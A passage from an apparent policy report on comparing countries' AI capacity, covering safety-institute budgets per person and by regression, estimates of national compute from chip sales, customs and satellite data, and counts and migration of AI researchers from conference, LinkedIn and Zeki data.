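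The share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills is useful to a company deciding where it could quickly assemble a team within commuting distance, but misleading as a guide to how many AI jobs a country has. Citing Stanford's data, Austin reports that nearly one in twenty Singaporean job advertisements asked for AI skills, compared with one in fifty in Australia. But if the number of advertisements is proportional to population, Australia has around 1.8 times as many AI jobs on offer (2% of 27 million people against 5% of 6 million).

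City-states also have an advantage in any per-person ranking. Singapore is a single dense city, whereas the American average includes rural counties with no AI industry. Goode and colleagues point out that some rankings treat Singapore as a country and others as a city. Comparing Singapore with San Francisco or London would remove much of this advantage, but few governments publish AI budgets for cities.

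### Choosing a denominator for oversight

Dividing an oversight budget by a measure of the regulator's workload might be better than dividing it by population. That workload depends on how many developers the regulator has to watch, how many models it has to test and how hard they are to test.

It makes sense to divide a country's inspection and enforcement budget by its number of frontier developers, because a government can most easily compel companies on its own territory. But most countries have no frontier developer, so their ratio would require dividing by zero. If a country has two and they merge, its oversight budget per developer would double without any new inspectors. Counting developers also treats a company with one model as the same amount of work to oversee as a company with ten.

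Dividing by the number of models released avoids some of these problems, but the result depends on whose models are counted. Britain and Singapore were each credited with one notable model in 2025. Britain therefore spends £66 million per domestic model, but that figure is misleading because much of its institute's work is on American models. The count of notable models also includes many that no testing body would treat as a serious risk. A better count would include every frontier model available in the country. However, companies sell largely the same models in Britain, Canada and Singapore, so the count would be nearly identical for all three, and dividing by it would rank them in the same order as their total budgets. The total is therefore usually the better figure for comparing countries' spending on pre-release testing.

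A budget is more informative when compared with the cost of the work a government needs to do. Suppose, as an invented example, that a testing body needs $5 million a year before it can test anything and another $2 million for each thorough test. Singapore's $7.8 million would pay for one test and Britain's $88.6 million for 41. If 20 frontier models came out that year, Britain could test them all, while Singapore would have to rely on other countries' results for 19. This comparison is hard to make because few governments publish what a test costs.

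A budget could also be divided by developers' spending, since richer companies can release more models and more capable ones. Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) similarly compared safety institutes' funding with private AI investment. The American institute had at most $10 million for 2024–25, the smallest sum announced by any government in the comparison, although the United States had by far the most private investment.

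Per person, Britain's institute budget is 33 times the American one, and per dollar of private AI investment it is 157 times. Stanford HAI put private AI investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain. CSIS put the British institute's budget that year at about $65 million. Britain therefore spent about $14,400 on its institute for every million dollars of private investment, and the United States spent about $92.

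The ratio of an oversight budget to AI developers' spending supports the argument that American oversight is small compared with the industry it oversees. It is a bad way to rank countries, because a weaker AI industry gives a country a higher score for the same budget. If a large developer left Britain, the country's ratio would rise even though its institute's budget had not grown. The scaling problem also applies, because dividing by developers' spending is fair only if a company that spends ten times as much needs ten times as much oversight. The extra spending may lead to more dangerous models that take longer to test, or it may just pay for more data centres to run the same model.

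### Replacing the ratio with a residual

A ratio fixes *b* at 1 before anyone looks at the data. A regression estimates it. Taking logarithms turns the scaling formula into a straight line:

$$\ln S = \ln a + b \ln P$$

An analyst plots each country's budget against its population on logarithmic scales and fits a least-squares line with slope *b*. Each country's residual is its vertical distance above or below the line. Converting the residual back from logarithms gives the country's actual budget divided by the budget expected for its population.

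The calculation below uses four institute budgets from 2024. The British figure comes from CSIS. The calculation spreads Canada's C$50 million and Singapore's S$50 million over five years and converts them to US dollars using values from CSIS and the Centre for Future Generations. It treats the American $10 million for 2024–25 as one year's budget.

| Country | Population | Yearly budget | Per person | Expected from the fitted line | Actual ÷ expected |
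|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 6 million | $7.4 million | $1.23 | $9.8 million | 0.76 |
| Britain | 68 million | $65 million | $0.96 | $14.4 million | 4.5 |
| Canada | 41 million | $7.2 million | $0.18 | $13.3 million | 0.54 |
| United States | 340 million | $10 million | $0.03 | $18.5 million | 0.54 |

Singapore has the largest budget per person, but Britain's budget is, by a wide margin, the furthest above what the fitted line predicts for a country's size. Canada spends six times as much per person as the United States, yet both countries' budgets are equally far below the line.

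The fitted slope is 0.16, much closer to a fixed cost (a slope of 0) than to proportional growth (a slope of 1). But four countries are far too few to establish this, and the 95% confidence interval for *b* runs from about −1.7 to 2.0, which includes 1. Leaving Britain out lowers the slope to 0.08. A more reliable analysis would need dozens of budgets defined in the same way, and could then test whether other variables, such as national income or the number of frontier developers, explain the differences better than population does.

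Even a precise regression would describe what governments usually spend, which may be very different from what they need to spend. If every government underfunded its testing body, a country exactly on the line would still be underfunded. A country's distance from the line also reflects everything missing from the equation, including errors in the budgets. Singapore's position, for example, depends heavily on how much of the Digital Trust Centre's money goes to AI safety.

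With so little data, an analyst can instead work out what value of the exponent *b* would reverse the order of two countries. In the 2024 figures, Britain's budget was 8.8 times Singapore's and its population 11.3 times as large. Britain ranks above Singapore for any *b* below about 0.89 (ln 8.8 ÷ ln 11.3), so someone who thinks testing is mostly a fixed cost can rank Britain higher without knowing *b* exactly. Singapore ranks above the United States for any *b* above about 0.07, but this ranking is much less secure because a testing team's costs might barely depend on population.

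## Where computing power is, who owns it and who can use it

Private companies own most of the world's AI hardware, so government budgets are a poor guide to how much compute a country has. Researchers have to estimate national totals from chip sales, customs records, satellite images, building permits and company statements.

### From chips to a national total

AI chips differ enormously in speed, so analysts first convert them to H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* follows Epoch AI's method, which divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit (low-precision) operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. The total is then

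$$C = \sum_i n_i \times \frac{p_i}{p_{\text{H100}}}$$

where *n* is the number of chips of each type and *p* is the peak speed of that type. A thousand chips at 2.5 times the H100's speed and 2,000 chips at 0.8 times its speed come to 4,100 H100-equivalents.

How useful a chip is for running a large model depends on its memory and how fast it passes data to other chips, as well as its peak speed. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because its peak speed is the same, although it has much more memory. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

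The broadest estimates of computing power are based on chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers the five largest designers of dedicated AI chips: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Sales exceed the number of chips in use because buyers need time to install them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running by then if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

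Customs records help to show where the chips went. Almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so analysts can follow the trade from there and add the chips that China makes itself (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

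Analysts can estimate the computing power of single sites from satellite images and permits. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses images and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the chips can draw at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. It then estimates how many chips that power could run, given which chips Huawei had available and how efficient they are. The resulting estimates are 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

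Converting a site's power use into an estimate of its computing power depends heavily on the type of chip. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent (170 megawatts ÷ 81,000), while OpenAI's data centres use about 1.1 (1.9 gigawatts ÷ 1.7 million). An analyst who wrongly assumed that Horinger had OpenAI's mix of chips would estimate about 152,000 H100-equivalents, nearly double the 81,000.

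### What the databases leave out

Epoch AI also keeps a database of more than 500 GPU clusters, groups of chips wired together. As of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the cluster performance recorded in the database, and China had 15%. Its compilers estimate that the database covers only 10–20% of the world total.

The clusters missing from the database may differ from those it lists. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. If Chinese clusters were half as likely as all others to appear in the database, China's true share would be 26% and America's 65%. The customs estimate is some reassurance that the database doesn't understate China's share, since it doesn't depend on anyone announcing a cluster and gives China a smaller share.

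The database also lists sites that don't exist yet. One is a rumoured Meta campus, marked "unlikely", with 20 million H100-equivalents. That is as many as companies worldwide had bought by the end of 2025. TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025* doesn't separate planned sites from working ones. It ranks the United Arab Emirates second in the world, with 23.1 million H100-equivalents, and China far below, with 400,000. Two planned projects in Abu Dhabi, which the cluster database puts at 20 million and 2.5 million, would account for nearly all of the Emirati total. Both are part of the same campus, so the total may count some chips twice.

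A newer database covers large data centres. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that it included more than 60 sites in July 2026, with about 27% of the world's AI compute. By September it included 86 sites and 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Nobody could have built that much in two months, so most of the increase must come from researchers adding existing sites to the database. A forecaster could easily mistake it for a construction boom.

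### Counts, performance and data centres per head

Stanford HAI's 2026 index lists 85 state-backed clusters in China, 44 in Europe and Central Asia and 41 in North America. But a small university machine counts as much as a giant one, and the list excludes private clusters, which hold most American compute.

The largest sites differ so much in size that counting them is nearly meaningless. Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. That implies Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly three times the total that TRG Datacenters gives for 230 Chinese clusters, although the Chinese total is older and probably too low. Counting chips instead of clusters is better but still overstates China's capacity, because China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but 10% of their combined performance. The average chip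 in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

Dividing the number of clusters by population makes it a worse measure of computing power. On TRG's figures, Finland leads with 0.9 clusters per million people, followed by the United Arab Emirates with 0.7, the United States with 0.55 and China with 0.16. But Finland's five clusters together hold 72,000 H100-equivalents, about a sixteenth of Colossus 2's total. A data centre near Helsinki can serve customers in Hamburg as easily as customers in Finland, so there's no reason for its size to follow Finland's population. A per-person figure is useful for judging the strain on a country's electricity supply, though megawatts per person would be better for that than data centres per person.

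### Location, ownership, law and use

A country's "share of world compute" can refer to chips located there, owned by its companies, subject to its laws or used by its developers. Published figures cover some of these more fully than others.

| Question | Evidence | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do the chips stand? | Compute acquired since 2022, mainly from customs records | 72% | About 10% |
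| Who owns them? | Compute sold by the end of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% |
| Whose law applies? | Case by case | No single figure | No single figure |
| Who uses them? | Estimates for individual developers | Five leading developers use under half of the world total | No comparable figure |

The American ownership figure covers only Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that their share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. The figure doesn't show where the chips are, because companies can build data centres abroad, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out. Some of these companies' chips are in Europe and Asia.

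The Chinese ownership figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* and leaves out smuggled chips, which probably explain much of the gap between 5% and 10%. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them. Epoch AI estimated how many in two ways. Researchers collected allegations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false reports and undetected cases. Separately, they estimated how many smuggled chips dealers were selling inside China. Every smuggled chip has to leave the supply chain and find a buyer, so the two estimates should roughly agree, and their ranges overlap substantially.

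Combined estimates of the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to the roughly one million H100-equivalents bought legally (5% of the 20 million total) would raise China's share to about 8%. The ends of the range would give 6.5% and 13%. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a separate estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025.

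Smuggling also distorts the figures for the countries along the route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. An estimate based only on Malaysian records would therefore count billions of dollars of servers as Malaysia's that may now be running in China.

Chips can also be on Chinese territory without adding to what Chinese developers can use. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026), citing Reuters, describes about 600,000 Nvidia H200s sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland. If each counts as one H100-equivalent, they amount to more than half of the computing power Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025.

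Huawei is unlikely to fill the gap soon. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips.

### Whose law reaches a chip

A government has different powers over companies based in its country than over buildings on its land. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish these two connections for 47 countries and territories. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland occupy nine positions in the AI supply chain, but activity on Swiss soil accounts for only one. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four through activity on its territory. Liu and Turobov stress that neither connection alone gives a government control.

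The Emirati and American governments would both have power over the planned campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati company, is to build it and run it with several American companies, and OpenAI is to use part of it. The Emirates could inspect the buildings or cut off their electricity. The United States could refuse export licences for the chips and give orders to the American operators. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can also demand data that American companies hold on servers abroad. All of this compute would be listed under the Emirates in a table of compute by location, but if the two governments disagreed about a dangerous model, the United States might well have more influence.

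Owning chips at home may still give a country some protection. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future, argues that foreign governments would hesitate to cut off a continent that owned a meaningful share of the world's compute. That seems plausible for chips that European companies own, but much less so for chips that American cloud companies own in Europe, because those companies must also obey the US government.

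### Who gets to use the chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the cluster database, warns that a supercomputer's location doesn't show who uses it, because many owners rent theirs out over the internet. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, belongs to SpaceX's AI division, xAI. Its competitor Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The deal greatly increased Anthropic's computing capacity and reduced xAI's, but the chips' location and owner stayed the same, so the figures for both didn't change.

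Companies can also rent computing power across borders. American controls restrict where companies can ship chips but generally allow Chinese firms to use them through cloud services abroad, according to Epoch AI. The computing power available to China is therefore greater than the amount located in the country or the amount owned by Chinese firms. ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't know how much greater unless it requires cloud companies to identify their customers, as banks have to.

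OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the AI compute in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15%. These estimates are tentative, especially for Google and Meta, which own about a third of the world's AI compute but use much of it for other purposes. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

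Two countries with the same total computing power could have very different capacities to develop frontier models. One might have a single developer with access to half of its chips, while the other might use its chips mostly for recommending videos. A national total also doesn't show how much computing power a government's own testers can use.

The share of computing power going to frontier developers is likely to grow. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and expand a third faster than the world total each year. They would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. If anything like that happens, national totals will become a better guide to frontier development, because a smaller share of chips will be used for anything else.

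### Waiting for electricity

A large data centre can't run its chips until it has a substation, a transmission line with spare capacity and enough generation to supply it. The fastest builders go from empty land to a working site in under two years. Some projects also need new power stations. The plan for a Meta site in Louisiana, for example, includes three turbines with a combined capacity of 2,260 megawatts.

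Data centers usually add power and buildings in stages. At Ellendale, North Dakota, the developer Applied Digital planned a 100-megawatt building for late 2025, a 150-megawatt building for mid-2026 and possibly another 150-megawatt building for 2027. A database entry of 400 megawatts for the site would be accurate only after the third building opened.

The world's stock of AI compute is roughly tripling each year, so delays sharply reduce a new site's share of it. A site that would have held 3% of world compute if it had opened on time holds 1% if its grid connection comes a year late. A firm date for connecting power is therefore probably more useful for forecasting a country's share than the number of chips announced in a press release.

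### How well compute predicts capability

Complete data on where the world's chips are would help a forecaster only if compute still predicted who builds the best models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives reasons to doubt that it does so reliably. He writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some took considerably less.

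This casts doubt on databases of training compute, since their figures for secretive developers are outsiders' estimates. But the disclosure comes from one company and covers "most" models, which may exclude the largest. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could have used more compute.

A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 2.9 million chip-days on H100s. This assumes each chip works at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, or about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second.

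| Hardware working on a single run | Days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations (calculated) |
|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 290 |
| Horinger (81,000 H100-equivalents) | 36 |
| Colossus 2 (about 1.2 million) | 2.5 |

These times assume that every site uses its chips equally well, which favors sites with Huawei chips. Even so, a Chinese site with 7% of the capacity of the largest American site could in principle train a model on the scale of most 2026 Claude models in a month or two.

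Developers keep buying chips because the final training run uses only a small share of their computing power. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take less than 0.5% of a year's computing at the capacity OpenAI had reached by the end of 2025. The rest goes to experiments, other models and serving customers. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which makes sense because better algorithms come partly from running many experiments.

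Algorithmic progress makes compute a less reliable way to compare countries if some developers have better algorithms than others. If every developer learns the same techniques, they can all do more with the same number of chips, and a country with ten times the compute keeps its advantage. If one company keeps its best methods secret, it can lead with less hardware, and a chip count would not show its advantage. Anthropic thinks it trains models more efficiently than its competitors do, according to McCandlish.

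A country's total compute is also a poor predictor of how many notable models it will produce. On the customs estimate, China has about one-seventh of America's compute (10 ÷ 72), yet Stanford HAI credited it with 35 notable models in 2025 to America's 59. Notable models are often far from the frontier, so the counts don't show that China is that close to America at the frontier. Epoch AI cautions that, among the leading American developers, those with the most compute don't necessarily have the best models. A very low national total is still good evidence that a country won't train a frontier model soon, but among countries with enough compute to train one, the totals are a much weaker guide to which will lead.

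Kaplan's article examines another possible measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before developers train it further. A lower loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. But it doesn't measure improvements from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as coding. Developers also rarely publish this figure, so for now it can't be used to compare countries.

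### What compute data offer a regulator

Compute data are most useful to a regulator for finding large sites, because a building that draws as much power as a small city is hard to hide. Epoch AI's researchers, who have no legal powers, used satellite images and permits to find sites with 44% of the world's AI compute. A government that can demand electricity records and send inspectors should do considerably better on its own territory.

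Seeing a site is much easier than knowing what its chips are doing. Officials need records from the operator to tell a training run from a video recommendation service. To learn who is renting the chips, they need the customer checks that ChinaTalk recommends. Tavenner describes growing interest among American policymakers in location verification, which helps officials determine where a chip is. This could expose a smuggled chip, but it wouldn't reveal which model the chip was training.

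Smaller training runs would make site monitoring less useful. McCandlish says that a legal threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would miss some capable models, and that relying on it meant the rules did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for large developers. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish a run of that size in 29 days. It would need about 11 megawatts at OpenAI's ratio, less than a tenth of Horinger's power, and would be far harder to spot from space.

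A regulator enforcing the lower threshold would therefore depend mostly on reports from developers and cloud companies. The LessWrong user backslashN worries that Anthropic's disclosure undermines proposals for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because dangerous training might soon fit on unmonitored hardware. That concern is serious for training but less so for large-scale deployment, because serving hundreds of millions of people still takes enormous numbers of chips. A regulator who knows where the largest data centres are knows where much of that use has to happen.

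## Counting AI researchers and following their moves

Better algorithms depend on people as well as chips, so comparisons of countries' development capacity usually include a count of AI researchers. No official statistic covers them worldwide. Analysts instead use the author lists of leading conferences, professional profiles on sites such as LinkedIn, or commercial databases, and the choice of source can change which country ranks first.

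### Authors at leading conferences

NeurIPS, a yearly machine-learning conference, rejects about three-quarters of the papers it receives. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from the Chicago think tank MacroPolo, treats researchers whose papers NeurIPS accepts as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers and records where they studied and where they work.

The tracker infers nationality from the country of a researcher's first degree, so someone who grew up in Delhi and went to MIT at 18 counts as American. It describes 42% of top researchers in 2022 as foreign nationals working in another country, but strictly they are people working outside the country of their first degree.

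Some of these studies also use small samples. In an earlier study, MacroPolo (2019) checked 69 of the 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames and reported a margin of error of 7.8 percentage points, but the standard formula gives about 11 points for a share near one half.

The trend is too large for sampling error to explain. Researchers with a first degree from China made up 29% of the authors in 2019 and 47% in 2022. *China is winning the AI talent race*, a 2026 article in The Economist, puts the figure at 51% for 2025, while the American share fell from about 20% to 12% between 2019 and 2025. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that American institutions employed 59% of the sampled authors in 2019 and 42% in 2022, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%.

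These shares come from a conference that nearly doubled in size, from 1,428 papers to 2,671. If the number of authors per paper stayed the same, the number of authors working in the United States grew by about a third even though the country's share fell, and the number working in China almost quintupled.

Conference lists miss researchers who don't publish, including many of the people building frontier models. Industry produces more than 90% of notable models, and several leading American developers now keep their training methods secret. Someone who leaves a university for one of them may disappear from the conference data just as they start working on a frontier model. The leading Chinese developer DeepSeek still publishes papers naming hundreds of authors. Conference data therefore probably understate America's frontier workforce more than China's.

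### Professional profiles

LinkedIn data includes engineers who never write papers. According to Stanford HAI, LinkedIn counts a member as AI talent if they list at least two AI engineering skills or have ever held an AI job. Members report their own skills and locations, and a member who changes their location from Paris to London counts as a migrant. Nationality doesn't affect the count, so an American returning home from London is counted the same way as a British engineer moving to California.

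The LinkedIn data exclude mainland China and Japan, and their coverage of other countries is uneven. The OECD's methodological note, *LinkedIn data*, requires LinkedIn to cover at least 40% of a country's labour force, but makes an exception for India because of its economic importance.

Self-reported skills can also change much faster than real ones. According to The State of AI, the property firm CBRE used LinkedIn profiles to count 751,000 AI-skilled workers in the United States and Canada in June 2026, up 45%, or about 233,000 people, in a year. In 2023, universities in the two countries awarded only about 229,000 bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees in all computing subjects. Much of the increase must come from existing workers adding AI to their profiles.

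A narrower definition gives a much smaller workforce. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* counts only jobs that need specialised knowledge and contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems. This count is a closer measure of development capacity, although it still includes many people who adapt existing models.

### Zeki's database

Zeki, a British data company, looks for people who have contributed to AI research, data repositories or new models, then collects their career histories from the open web. Stanford HAI uses its records of 658,000 people in 21 countries. Each person counts toward the country where they work that year. If a career history stops, Zeki keeps using the last known location, so someone who left the United States without updating a profile can remain in the American total.

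The database covers only companies and academic institutions and misses people whose work is entirely secret, so it is of little use for counting the technical staff governments employ to test models. The 2024 edition had 140,000 people, according to HRTech Cube (2024), but the database's size varies between editions, so comparing their totals would mostly measure changes in the database.

Some of Zeki's national totals look doubtful. It lists 6,280 people in Japan and 6,610 in Singapore, although Japan has about twenty times as many inhabitants. Zeki probably finds it harder to trace careers in Japan, where fewer people may post their work history in English.

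Stanford HAI's count of AI authors and inventors doesn't include China. It credits the United States with 220,520, far ahead of India with 50,460, and describes the American total as the largest of any country, but the data support that claim only for countries other than China. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites an estimate from the research-data company Digital Science that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. Definitions of "active" vary, but the United States may well be second.

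### What fell by 89%

The best-known migration figure comes from Stanford HAI, which reports that 89% fewer AI researchers and developers are moving to the United States than in 2017, and 80% fewer than a year earlier. The Next Web (2026) misstated the second figure, claiming that 80% of the decline since 2017 happened in the last year. On Stanford HAI's figures, the share is about half. If the 2017 figure is 100, the latest is 11 and the previous year's is 55 (11 ÷ 0.2), so the last year accounts for 44 of the 89 points.

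A bigger problem is that the original wording describes arrivals, while the chart Stanford HAI places beside it shows net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. The American net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell to 26.0 in 2025. The 89% and 80% figures very likely describe net flow too.

A small drop in arrivals can cause a large drop in net flow. Suppose 1,000 researchers arrive in a year and 870 leave, for a net flow of 130. If arrivals fall about 10% the next year, to 896, and departures stay the same, net flow falls 80%, to 26.

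A moderate fall in arrivals would fit the consultancy BCG's (2026) estimate that AI workers' moves between countries fell 12% worldwide in 2025. But BCG defines AI workers far more broadly than Zeki does, and arrivals in the United States may have fallen more than the world average.

Late profile updates make the latest year especially uncertain. Zeki smooths its series with a 12-month average, but averaging can't add moves that people haven't yet recorded. Zeki's data show Canada and Germany losing AI talent in 2025, while LinkedIn's data, also in the 2026 index, show both gaining it. Stanford HAI reports LinkedIn's net gain for the United States as 1.22 per 10,000 members in one chart and 0.92 in another. Zeki and LinkedIn both show the United States still gaining more AI talent than it loses.

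### Why the stock changes slowly

The number of researchers in a country changes like this:

$$S_{t+1} = S_t + A - D + G - E$$

A country's stock of AI researchers grows when researchers arrive from abroad or people are newly trained in the country, and shrinks when researchers move abroad or leave the field. Migration affects the stock only through the difference between arrivals and departures, which is small compared with the stock.

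Zeki's flow figures appear to be monthly averages, because the chart shows a 12-month rolling average and its values are multiples of one-twelfth. If so, the 2025 figure of 26.0 means a net gain of 312 people a year. The calculation below applies three years' rates to the stock of 220,520.

| Net migration at the rate of | People a year (calculated) | Share of the stock | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
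| 2017 (26 ÷ 0.11 × 12) | 2,840 | 1.3% | 28,400 |
| 2024 (26 ÷ 0.20 × 12) | 1,560 | 0.7% | 15,600 |
| 2025 (26 × 12) | 312 | 0.1% | 3,120 |

If net migration stayed at the 2025 rate instead of returning to the 2017 rate, the United States would have about 2,500 fewer researchers after a year, or 1.1% of the current total. After ten years the difference would be about 25,000, or 11%. That is a serious loss, but it would take most of a decade to become obvious in the total number of researchers.

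BCG's *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?* (2025) uses a wider definition and gives a similar result. It puts the American AI workforce at 488,000 and its net gain from abroad at 32,000 over three years. If that gain fell by 80%, the United States would add about 8,500 fewer people a year, or 1.7% of the workforce.

Established researchers also tend to stay. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers with first degrees from China who had papers at NeurIPS in 2019 and were then working in the United States. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. That is a loss of about 2.3% a year. At that rate, a group with no replacements would take about 30 years to halve.

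A large number of AI researchers can hide a problem with recruitment. Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that more of China's best young researchers are staying in China from the start, and they don't count as departures from the United States because they never moved there. Students matter most for recruitment. Non-citizens earn nearly half of American PhDs in AI-related fields, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025). A student who arrives before publishing anything may enter Zeki's data as a new American researcher and never appear as a migrant. If fewer students came this year, the resulting shortage of researchers might not show until the missing students would have graduated.

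### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American systems, which made its staff a test case for how much training in the United States matters. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes the team as "entirely educated in China". The Hoover Institution (2026) traced the 356 people named on the company's seven main papers and found that 80 had held an American affiliation at some point.

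Most of the team appears to be home-grown. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Affiliations are unknown for another 85. If all of those had spent their careers in China, the share among all 356 authors would be 65%, and if none had, it would be 41%. Either way, a large part of a leading Chinese developer's research staff never worked or studied at a foreign university or company.

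In the same study, 70% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, while 87% of the researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's study stayed in the United States. Both figures can be right because the studies started with different people. Hoover started with contributors to a Chinese company's papers, so returnees were bound to be common. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people already working in the United States, so their study is the better guide to how many leave, though it can't show what younger researchers who arrived after 2019 will do.

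Migration tables also count every departure equally, although some matter more than others. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten researchers who went back, founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. Many American start-ups now build on Kimi and other open Chinese models.

### Density, totals and small teams

Switzerland leads Zeki's ranking with 110.5 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants, followed by Singapore with 109.5. The United States has 64.8, but Switzerland and Singapore together have only about 16,600 such people, less than 8% of the American total. LinkedIn's data put Israel first, Singapore second and Switzerland fifth, whereas Israel is eleventh on Zeki's list. LinkedIn divides by its membership instead of the whole population, so a country can rank higher because fewer people in other occupations have profiles.

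Density is useful for judging how much of a country's workforce could help spread AI through the economy. It's a poor guide to frontier development, because a developer needs enough specialists in one organisation, whatever the size of the country's population. Zeki counts about 12 AI specialists per 100,000 people in South Korea, roughly a tenth of Singapore's figure, yet only the United States and China produced more notable models than South Korea did in 2025. Zeki may undercount South Korea's specialists, but it would have to miss about nine in ten to explain the whole gap with Singapore.

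Total numbers matter more, though mostly as a minimum. DeepSeek's 356 authors equal 0.16% of America's AI researchers, and only 31 of them appear on all seven papers. The United States and China could each staff hundreds of teams that size, and Switzerland's 9,980 researchers would in theory be enough for 28. Once a country has a few thousand capable researchers, frontier work probably depends less on their number than on whether some of them have the right experience, a well-run organisation and a lot of compute.

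DeepSeek recruited its 356 researchers from a very large pool, which makes it easier to find exceptional people, so another team of that size might not do as well. Analysts also chose to study DeepSeek because it succeeded. Similar teams that failed attract less attention, so DeepSeek's example can't show how likely a team of that size is to reach the frontier.

Forecasters would benefit most from knowing how many people at each developer have helped train a frontier model, but companies rarely publish that number. The Mainstream's *Frontier AI Moneyball reveals a new generation of talent* (2025) reports that Zeki has tried to identify the top 2,000 people in frontier AI. Such lists may work better in hindsight if they rely on reputation, because a team's success can raise its members' citation counts. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations in Hoover's 2025 study and 681 a year later,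 partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's own papers.

### When AI does part of the research

All these measures assume that research capacity grows with the number of human researchers. That becomes less true as AI does more of the work. If AI does a share *s* of a team's research and each person still does as much as before, *N* people produce as much as *N* ÷ (1 − *s*) people working without AI. A team of 1,000 with AI doing 10% of the work would match about 1,111 unaided researchers, while a team of 300 with AI doing 75% would match 1,200.

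The effect on national comparisons depends on who has the best AI. If every developer can buy equally good models, *s* may be similar everywhere, and the ratio between two countries' headcounts will still be informative. If a few companies use stronger models internally than they sell, headcounts will understate the lead of the countries where those companies work. AI systems that do research need chips to run on, so part of what analysts now count as talent will depend on compute.

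The counts will also become less reliable. AI can help less experienced people write papers, publish datasets and release adapted models, which are the outputs Zeki uses to find researchers. A country's total could then rise quickly without an increase in the number of people able to lead a frontier training run.

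## Private investment and business research spending

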